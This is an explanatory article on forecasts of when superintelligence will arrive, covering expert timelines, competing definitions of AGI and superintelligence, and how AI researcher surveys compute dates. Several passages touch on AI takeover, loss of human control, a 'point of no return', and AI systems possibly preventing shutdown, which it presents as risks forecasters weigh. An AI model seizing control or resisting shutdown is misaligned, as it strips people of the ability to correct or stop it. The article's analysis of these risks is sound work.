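# Timelines to superintelligence: why expert estimates range from a few years to a century

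## What is being forecast, and how far apart the forecasts are

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far surpasses the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. People disagree about how far it must surpass them, and at which tasks. A *timeline* is a forecast of when superintelligence, or some milestone on the way to it, will arrive. Strictly, it is a probability distribution over dates, though most people hear only a single year. AI researchers, heads of AI companies, professional forecasters and philosophers have offered timelines ranging from next year to the next century.

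Forecasters also predict different milestones. Some predict when we will have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive work. Others predict transformative AI, usually defined as AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Still others predict when machines will be able to do every human job, or only when they will be able to take over AI research.

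The shortest forecasts became shorter in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported on 5 November that the AI company Anthropic was making progress very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of its own models. Mother Jones called the report the most influential new evidence in the debate. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward the dates forecast by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group.

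Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his odds to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind compared dates in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), and Patel defended his own date in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord had set out his forecast earlier that year in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The last two rows of the table are group results, one from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, published in June 2026, and the other from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues.

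| Who | What event | Date or probability | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, to Patel | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year | Companies do not slow down |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, to Patel | Superintelligence | 2027 | Companies do not slow down substantially |
| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
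| Dwarkesh Patel, in Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | None stated |
| Toby Ord, in Forethought | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years | None stated |
| Ege Erdil, to Patel | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, on a demanding definition | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI researchers, in the survey by Grace and colleagues | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 80% interval from years to centuries | Science goes on without major disruption |

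The top rows should count for less than the same number of independent forecasts, because they come from people who know one another and were all reacting to the same METR report. Mother Jones describes a small world of nonprofits (Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR) and calls the idea that AI might overthrow a government by May 2027 an outlier. It found that even in that world, most people expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares many of the group's worries, put the chance of AI able to take over AI research in 2027 at less than 50%, "but not so far under 50%".

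### How to read a forecast

A forecast given as a single year leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. Ord, in Forethought, discusses a distribution that Kokotajlo had published before the METR report, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year (the mode) was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median, the date by which he thought arrival as likely as not, was 2030. He also put 10% on arrival within one year and 10% on arrival more than 25 years away. A minister who asks when to expect such AI should be told 2030, but one who asks how early to be ready for it should be told 2027.

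The curve is lopsided because the event cannot happen in the past but could happen any distance in the future. The long tail on the right makes the median later than the mode. Ord thinks a policymaker who heard "no idea when it will happen" would be better informed than one who heard "4 years", since nearly everyone would take "4 years" to mean three to five.

Confusion between mode and median has produced misleading headlines. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), tells a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year, or mode, and that their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the story's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that this median had moved later by publication.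 In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* compared the old 2027 date with a new date of 2034 for superintelligence and reported a delay. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the group complained that newspapers had compared an old mode with a new median.

Some forecasts did change. Lifland's median for AI that beats top experts moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026. By November he and his colleagues gave the same milestone a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. These forecasts can change so much within a year that a citation needs the month as well as the year.

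A small invented example shows how far apart two nearly identical views can sound. Anna and Ben are thinking about the same kind of AI, and they hold these beliefs:

| Chance that it arrives within | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% | 42% | 52% | 70% |
| Ben | 25% | 38% | 50% | 68% |

A reporter asks Anna whether governments should worry, and she says yes, because superintelligence could be here in ten years. Another reporter asks Ben when he expects it, and he gives his median, fifty years. The headlines differ by four decades, although Anna's and Ben's probabilities never differ by more than five percentage points in the table. When curves are this flat, a small change in probability can also move the median by decades. If Ben reads a persuasive report and raises his probability of superintelligence within 25 years from 38% to 50%, his median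 falls from fifty years to twenty-five.

Erdil is a real example of this. He told Patel that his median for full automation is 2040, but he also gives around a 20% chance that an *intelligence explosion* (a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI) will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. Comparing only the dates 2027 and 2040 would exaggerate their disagreement. Patel had expected a debate, but he reports that the two agreed the difference in probability was not huge and that either probability was reason enough to have a plan.

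A forecast's conditions matter as much as its date. Christiano's one in three assumes that the companies carry on as they are. A reader who thinks a slowdown is as likely as not, and that it would cut the chance to one in twenty, would put the overall chance at about 19% (half of 33% plus half of 5%). Christiano wants the companies to pause, and Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so these forecasters hope the condition behind their own forecasts will not hold. If it doesn't, nobody will be able to score those forecasts as right or wrong.

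The panel's 2050 is conditional in a different way. The median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100, and 2050 is the median if that happens. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%, and its unconditional median is some years later. This calculation is rough because medians across a group do not multiply exactly. The panel's 2050 is not directly comparable with Erdil's 2040, because it leaves out futures in which AGI doesn't arrive this century, and Erdil's forecast has no such stated restriction.

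### Ten years or a hundred

Experts were this far apart long before the current boom. IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) gathered the views of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and others. For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews with prominent people in AI, Martin Ford asked each interviewee for a median forecast, the date by which there would be at least a 50% probability of AGI. Kurzweil and Brooks gave the earliest and latest dates in what Ford called a "very informal survey".

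Of the 23 people asked, five declined to guess. The list of the other 18 answers, printed by the book's publisher, Packt, begins with 2029, 2036 and 2038. Most of the 18 wanted to stay anonymous, but Kurzweil went on the record with 2029 and Brooks with 2200. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) presented those two dates as a choice between 11 years and 182. Brooks said machines would be about as smart as a mouse by 2029.

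Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI* reports an average guess of 2099 and adds that a number of participants thought AGI possible within twenty years. One extreme answer can easily distort an average, but removing Brooks's guess lowers this one only to about 2093, so several of the anonymous guesses must have been very late as well. Ford asked everybody the same question, so much of the gap between guesses reflects different expectations about speed, though some of it probably reflects different ideas of what "human-level" means.

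Since then, the whole range of forecasts has shifted earlier. Ord quotes Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, as saying that "long" timelines have become "crazy short". Before ChatGPT, ten to twenty years counted as a short timeline, but by 2026 many defenders of long timelines gave that estimate.

Company leaders did much to make the near dates familiar. OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence*, in May 2023, that superintelligence might be achievable within ten years, which meant by May 2033. In September 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Intelligence Age* of "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then is March 2030 and three thousand is December 2032, so the later date nearly matches OpenAI's. Forethought quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to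 happen in 2026-2027", and a month later that a comparable level would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI to start to emerge between 2030 and 2035, and the chief executive of the Chinese company Baidu thought it was more than ten years away.

By August 2026 Altman had told *Time* that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. In November Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Altman's two statements concern different things, so he could be right about AGI in 2026 and still be waiting for superintelligence in 2032.

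These executives have money and reputation at stake, which gives them reasons to forecast both earlier and later dates. Forecasting an early date helps a company raise capital, recruit and look important to governments, but it also invites regulation and embarrasses the executive if the forecast proves wrong. Forecasting a late date calms regulators and the public but weakens the case for spending enormous sums now. Correcting every executive's forecast by adding the same number of years would therefore be a mistake.

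By September 2026, the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger had settled five high-profile public predictions in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) and marked four as misses. The misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's claim that agents would join the workforce that year. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, judged company leaders more favorably in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that over 18 months they had been only slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else had expected progress to be slower than it was. Events that leaders promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

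The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Todd counts a prediction that came true four months late as nearly right, but it is a miss on a website where predictions pass or fail by their deadline. Neither record covers superintelligence itself, and five predictions, chosen because they attracted attention, are a small sample.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and he has no company to promote. On 11 November 2026 he said he had been warning that AI might become smarter than people within ten years. Then he heard Christiano lecture in Toronto, to the effect that "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months. And that's terrifying", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026). He promised to pass the message on, and two days later he took part in a summit of European Union leaders in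 Dublin, as NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026) reported.

Many accounts treated this as Hinton's new date. His own range that week was three to ten years, according to Amar Ujala's report on his warning (2026), so his outer limit had not moved. Christiano's lectures also concerned a different event, an AI *takeover*, in which AI systems rather than humans decide what happens on Earth. He spoke of a high risk of this within three years. In September he had put a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). In Toronto he spoke of something like a coin flip, but on the condition that the laboratories build as fast as they can. The two figures may differ because he changed his mind, because the condition changed, or both.

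### Which event, and what speed

Comparing two forecast dates requires knowing which event each one refers to. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, lists several events that people confuse: AI with a particular ability, a visible effect on the physical world, AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and open takeover. One person can consistently forecast a different date for each.

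Forecasters also differ in how fast they expect progress towards that event to be. This is the main difference between Erdil and Kokotajlo, who disagree about how much AI research done by AI would speed up further AI research. Rising benchmark scores do not settle the matter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect the same benchmark results as a colleague and still forecast a much later date, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to how close machines are to doing all human work.

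## What counts as superintelligence

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good, defines such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is a demanding standard, because the machine must beat the cleverest person at every kind of thinking. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to design better machines than people could.

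The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word *superintelligence* with his 2014 book of that name, which gives two slightly different definitions. In the first, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In the second, superintelligences "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". The first definition covers more domains, but the second sets a higher standard by comparing machines with the best human minds rather than humans in general. Forecasters who rely on the book therefore have to choose a definition before giving a date.

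### The wording forecasters use

Much of the debate in late 2026 uses four milestones from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025):

- An *automated coder* can take over all the coding work of an AI company.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) can "fully automate AI R&D, making all human researchers obsolete".
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI) matches or beats the top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks".
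- An *artificial superintelligence* (ASI) is further ahead. Its lead over the best humans must be twice their own lead over "the median professional", again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The project measures both leads in standard deviations, which show how far someone is from the middle of a group. Suppose the best person at some task is one in a million, or about 4.75 standard deviations above the median. An ASI would have to be another 9.5 above that, or about 14 in all, which is equivalent to an IQ score of more than 300. The "median professional" is also hypothetical, defined as the person who would rank in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, the American college-entrance test, had trained for the job. Nobody could check any of this directly, so the ASI milestone is more useful in the project's computer model than as an event to watch for.

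People who discuss the project's forecasts often define superintelligence more loosely than the project does. The blogger Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, treats the TED-AI forecast as a forecast of superintelligence. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, also counts a SAR. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027, so by Mowshowitz's definition they think superintelligence will probably arrive that year. They put TED-AI at 35 to 65%, which makes superintelligence about as likely as not by Tadepalli's definition. By the project's own definition it can be no more likely than that, because every ASI is also a TED-AI.

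AGI has more definitions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine definitions and criticizes Legg's for leaving open "what tasks?" and "which people?". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...".

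Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, instead proposed a series of levels based on how a system compares with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. "Competent AGI" must match the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th. The top level is a system that "outperforms 100% of humans", according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary. Morris and colleagues think Legg's definition of AGI fits the Competent level and OpenAI's fits the Exceptional level, so two people forecasting "AGI" may mean systems two levels apart.

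*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". In their survey, Grace and colleagues use the term *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) for the milestone at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects. According to the AI Futures Project's summary, Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines used the industrial revolution as the benchmark. Ord, in Forethought, suggests signs that are easier to check. He sets the threshold at roughly the point where AI could take over from humanity if its goals conflicted with ours, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or "has doubled the global rate of technological progress".

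### Five choices

All these definitions combine answers to the same five questions. How wide a range of work must the AI do? Who must it outperform? How reliable and cheap must it be? Must people already be using it? Is the definition about what the AI can do or what happens to the world?

| Definition | Breadth | Level | Reliability and cost | Possible or deployed | Ability or effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
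| Good's ultraintelligent machine | All intellectual work | Far above the cleverest person | Not stated | Possible | Ability |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Many or virtually all cognitive domains | Far above humans, or the best humans | Not stated | Possible | Ability |
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks | Median skilled adult | Reliability counts, cost does not | Possible | Ability |
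| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities | Well-educated adult | Accurate recall and speed count, cost does not | Possible | Ability |
| HLMI | Every task | Above human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Possible | Ability |
| SAR | AI research | Best researcher in the company | 1% of the company's computing power | Possible | Ability |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top experts | Half of US AI computing power for a tenth of remote jobs | Possible | Ability |
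| ASI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Far above the best humans | Not stated | Possible | Ability |
| Transformative AI, Ord in Forethought | Whatever is enough | Whatever is enough | Not stated | Mostly deployed | Mostly effect |

**Breadth.** A SAR only has to do AI research, so it might not be able to run a school or negotiate a treaty. Most definitions of AGI cover all cognitive work but not physical work. Morris and colleagues think physical skills make a system more general but are not required for AGI. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of today's AI, once proposed five tests for AGI, including cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. By 2025 he had endorsed the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which leaves out physical skills.

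Including physical work in the definition could make the date much later. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that it is easier to make a computer play expert checkers than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Moravec's explanation was that movement had been evolving for far longer than abstract reasoning. If he was right, progress on skills that look impressive in people is a poor guide to how much work remains.

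Cotra forecasts the broadest target, a *self-sufficient AI population*, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The term means AI systems, chips, power plants and robots that could keep making copies of the AI if every human died. The AI would have to mine quartz, make chips and repair the grid. Cotra thinks this might happen within five years of early 2026 and is more likely than not within ten.

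Breadth also comes in degrees. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise Morris and colleagues for sorting systems into just "narrow" and "general", and propose five levels of breadth.

**Level.** A definition can compare a system with a typical worker, a top expert or all of humanity working together. None of the definitions in the table requires a system to outperform humanity working together. Even a system that "outperforms 100% of humans" only has to beat each person individually, and a large laboratory can do things that no single member could. Hendrycks and colleagues reject "a superhuman aggregate" of everyone's knowledge as the standard for AGI.

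Definitions also differ on speed and numbers. Bostrom allowed for a superintelligence that is just like a human mind but faster. The AI Futures Project used to require that a SAR match the company's best researchers if they were thirty times faster and thirty times more numerous. In December 2025 it dropped both multipliers, so a SAR now only has to match the best researchers' productivity. A SAR date forecast in early 2025 therefore refers to a harder milestone than one forecast after the change.

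In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that chatbots were already AGI because they could attempt almost anything. Morris and colleagues replied that a system doesn't yet perform well enough if it can do mathematics but isn't reliably correct. Reliability matters more in longer jobs. If an AI gets each step right 95% of the time, and nobody catches its mistakes, it will finish a twenty-step job correctly only about 36% of the time.

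Unpredictable errors are worse than a steady error rate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) deals with systems that answer one question correctly and then give a confident but wrong answer to a similar-looking one. Such a system can be very good on average and still hard to use, because the user can't tell which answers need checking.

Cost could put the TED-AI and HLMI milestones years apart. A TED-AI must be able to do 95% of American remote jobs, after three months of preparation with the resources of a large technology company, but it only has to be able to do any tenth of them at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. At that rate, doing all of them would take about five times as much AI computing power as the country has. HLMI must be cheaper than human workers, so a TED-AI could exist for some time before its work was cheap enough to meet that part of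 the HLMI definition.

Definitions differ on whether a system must be deployed or only capable. Morris and colleagues argue that AGI should depend on what a system could do, because law, ethics and public opinion can all keep a capable system out of use. Cotra deliberately includes deployment in her definition. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to, and says that anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

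The word "automated" can mislead. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe an automated coder as AI for which the leading company "would rather fire its human software engineers than forego AI usage for coding". In November they used a similar test for a SAR. A company could pass such a test while employing all its engineers, because people and AI together may do better than either alone, so mass layoffs are not a reliable sign that the milestone has arrived.

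Superintelligence can be defined by a system's abilities or by its effects. Effects are easier to verify, since governments already collect statistics on unemployment and output, but they come later and depend on more than the system's abilities. According to Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, leaked documents reportedly showed that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion for OpenAI. A limited product could reach that figure if enough people subscribed, while a much more capable one could fall short if a competitor gave away something similar. Prediction platforms instead face the problem of turning an ability into a rule that a judge can apply.

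### Uneven ability

Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV in October 2026 that superintelligent AI could be a year to 18 months away. He also described today's AI as "spiky". He said AI systems "are already in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics, where OpenAI's internal models had recently solved several problems that had been open for decades after a few hours' work, but that they still fell short in aspects of common sense.

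Whether so uneven a machine has crossed a threshold depends on how one adds up its skills. Hendrycks and colleagues give a score out of 100, with ten points for each of ten abilities. They scored OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from August 2025, as follows:

| Ability | Points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 |
| General knowledge | 9 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 7 |
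| Hearing | 6 |
| Working memory | 4 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 |
| Vision | 4 |
| Speed | 3 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 |
| Total | 57 |

The same model scores 100% if measured by its best skill, 57% by its average and zero by its weakest. GPT-4, from 2023, averaged 27% and also scored zero for storing memories, so the average rose 30 points in two years while the weakest skill did not improve. A forecaster who extended the trend in the average would predict AGI around 2028, while one who extended the trend in memory storage would predict that it never arrives. Neither extrapolation is reliable with only two data points, but together they show how forecasters with the same evidence can disagree because they use different measures.

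Another weakness of the average as a test for superintelligence is that each ability earns at most ten points. A machine that solves problems no mathematician can solve therefore gets the same mark for mathematics as one that matches a well-educated adult. Turner's observation about mathematics would not change the score.

Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and comparing it on each with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. One benchmark is to beat the median person on all ten, and a harder one is to reach the 99th percentile on all of them. They avoid averaging across faculties because they think a serious weakness in any one would probably leave the system unable to do some real tasks that most people can do.

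A machine that passed this test would be well above the typical person, even though the threshold on each faculty is only the median. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would beat the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is higher, but it can't be more than half. Nobody can run the full test yet because, according to Burnell and colleagues, the available benchmarks have large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

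Morris and colleagues require a system to reach the level on "most" tasks, a standard between judging it by its average skill and judging it by its weakest. Whether a system meets this standard depends on how one counts tasks. Someone who lists algebra, geometry and calculus separately but treats common sense as one item will declare AGI earlier than someone who does the reverse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly argues that a system that beats humans in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the remaining 20%.

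A third approach is to watch only the dangerous skills. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) rejects AGI as the threshold because abilities will not all arrive together, and recommends tracking three of them: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. On this view, an AI could fail to qualify as AGI because it can't fold clothes, yet still threaten national security. Turner's list is persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity. The two lists overlap only on cybersecurity, mainly because Turner is concerned with an AI that does not reliably follow human intentions, while expert-level virology is at least as worrying when a human terrorist uses it.

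An AI's weakest skill is the right measure for estimating when AI could do all human work, since one missing ability can hold up a whole job. It is the wrong measure for estimating when AI becomes dangerous, because a system that can break into power stations and persuade employees to help it is dangerous even if its long-term memory is poor. The average across skills is a poor measure for either purpose, though it is useful for tracking progress.

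### How much a definition can move a date

Suppose two forecasters, Carla and David, both expect an automated coder in 2029, followed by a SAR, then a TED-AI, then machines that can do all physical work. Carla expects each step to take one year, while David expects fifteen. Someone asks them both when superintelligence will arrive.

| If "superintelligence" means | Carla's date | David's date | Years apart |
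|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | 2029 | 2029 | 0 |
| SAR | 2030 | 2044 | 14 |
| TED-AI | 2031 | 2059 | 28 |
| Full physical automation | 2032 | 2074 | 42 |

Changing the definition of superintelligence moves Carla's date by at most three years and David's by up to forty-five. David's date is therefore nearly meaningless until he says which event he has in mind, while Carla's choice of definition matters much less.

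The confusion can even make their forecasts appear in the wrong order. If David uses "superintelligence" to mean an automated coder and Carla uses it to mean full physical automation, he will say 2029 and she will say 2032. A newspaper would then report that David expects faster change, although Carla does.

How much a definition matters therefore depends on the expected length of *takeoff*, the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. Models of self-accelerating AI research try to estimate how fast takeoff will be, but the question is far from settled among forecasters. In December 2025 Lifland, in the AI Futures Project's account of its model, gave a 30% chance of getting from an automated coder to ASI within one year and 60% within three, leaving 40% for something slower. Lifland thus gave substantial weight to a takeoff at Carla's speed and some weight to one more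 like David's.

Tadepalli locates the main disagreement in the step from SAR to TED-AI. The AI Futures Project treats TED-AI as another milestone that a SAR would reach by doing more AI research. People with long timelines usually reply that a SAR would still lack data from fields outside AI, and that collecting it takes time however clever the researcher is. METR's November report on Anthropic is evidence about the automation of AI research but, as Tadepalli points out, not about what comes afterwards. Carla and David could both accept the report, move their forecasts for the automated coder from 2029 to 2027, and still be 42 years apart on full physical automation.

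The choice between TED-AI and ASI matters little when comparing forecasters as close as Kokotajlo and Lifland. They disagree about how quickly AI will improve at *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. When Lifland used his own estimate in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the time from automated coder to ASI rose from 1 year to 1.75, according to the AI Futures Project. The choice becomes important when comparing either of them with the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues. In that survey, even changing "every task" to "every occupation" produced much later dates.

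### The point of no return

Definitions also become less useful as AGI and superintelligence get closer. Ord, in Forethought, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain and superintelligence to the air above it. Hikers in the valley can plan for both, but once they are in the mist, they can argue about whether they have entered the cloud. By early 2026, people were already arguing about whether AGI had arrived. An article in *Nature* claimed that existing systems were AGI, and the policy writer Dean Ball said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model couldn't run a vending machine at a profit, but she didn't find the dispute very interesting.

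Some people would rather forecast something else. Mowshowitz's list of possible targets includes the *point of no return*, after which "human decisions can no longer change how things play out from there". A government that wants to pass a law or build defences has to finish before then, and it gains little from knowing whether the AI at that point will count as a TED-AI. Similarly, Ord chose his threshold for transformative AI because most plans need to produce results before it is reached.

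The point of no return may not come at the same time as any of the capability milestones. If a company hands its research over to a SAR whose goals nobody has checked, people might lose their ability to change course before a TED-AI exists. They might keep that ability even after an ASI exists, if the AI is trustworthy and its owners can still switch it off. Two forecasters who agree about the technology can therefore give different dates for the point of no return because they expect governments and companies to act differently.

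"Loss of control" is also hard to define. When Lifland wrote in November that humanity "might no longer be in control of our future within 3-12 months", a commentator who posts as janus asked what that meant in practice, and whether AI systems would prevent people from shutting them down. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon answered that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean something milder, like a gradual loss of influence. Janus also asked, "what if we already lost control 3 months ago?" Nobody has a test that would settle that question, so forecasts of lost control are harder to check than forecasts of an automated coder.

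Cotra considered forecasting when AI systems could take over the world, but chose the self-sufficient population instead, partly because she found "takeover" too confusing a term. AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own power supply would also destroy itself, so self-sufficiency has to come before that disaster. But she accepts that AI might control the world while still relying on people for physical work. Her milestone could therefore arrive years after the point of no return, and she warns against waiting for it before taking precautions.

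Governments need to know about the loss of control more than they need a definition of superintelligence, but anyone who dates the point of no return must still decide which abilities would be enough to cause it. If persuasion and hacking are enough, it could come before AI can do most jobs. If AI also needs its own robots and chip factories, David would put it closer to 2074 than to 2029.

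## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers on their timelines since 2016. It published the results of its fourth survey in September 2026. On average, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2098. These surveys provide little information about superintelligence until someone explains the 56-year gap, which requires knowing how AI Impacts calculates the two dates.

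### How AI Impacts gets a date

AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues. Its 2016 and 2022 surveys covered two conferences, and later surveys have covered five conferences and a journal. For the fourth survey, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents.

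AI Impacts randomly assigns some respondents a question about tasks, which asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and others a question about occupations, which asks about *full automation of labour* (FAOL). AI Impacts (2022) defines FAOL in its questionnaire as the point when "for any occupation, machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike, so the difference between their answers has to come from the questions. No respondent gave both of the dates that are 56 years apart.

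Each question comes in two versions. In the fixed-years version, respondents give the probability that the milestone will arrive within 10 years, 20 years and a longer period. In the fixed-probabilities version, they say how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. AI Impacts fits a smooth, lopsided curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three answers to estimate the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each year. It then averages these probabilities across respondents and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%.

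In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) checked both steps using the 2023 data. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves that matched every point exactly, though, the group result hardly changed.

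The choice of average makes more difference. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 35% and the median is 10%, both far from the third researcher's answer. The mean also barely changes when a sceptic becomes more sceptical. If one of two researchers answers 10% and the other lowers their answer from 1% to 0.1%, the mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. Adamczewski calculates that using the mean is roughly equivalent to ignoring any prediction below 10% or above 90%. Averaging years instead of probabilities would be worse, because a few people give enormous numbers. In 2023 the mean answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000.

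### Four surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the 2023 survey, is the source of the most widely quoted date, 2047. The table shows where that date falls in the series. The older FAOL dates are from *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, a question on a prediction market.

| Researchers answered in | Results published | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Years apart |
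|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2017 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| October 2023 | January 2024 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Some of these figures vary by a few years depending on how they are calculated. Later accounts give 2060 instead of 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey, and Adamczewski's rerun of the 2023 data gives 2110 instead of 2116 for FAOL. All the HLMI dates assume that science continues "without major negative disruption" (AI Impacts, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*).

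The expected wait for HLMI fell by 27 years, from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. Eight of those years are the time that passed between the two dates, and the other 19 are a change in the forecast. Most of that change came in the roughly fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which ChatGPT was released. Some of it may be due to the wider range of venues covered in 2023 rather than to researchers changing their minds.

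The researchers were less certain than the 50% dates suggest. In 2023, the average respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, two decades before the 50% date. The averaged curve doesn't reach 80% until 2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL.

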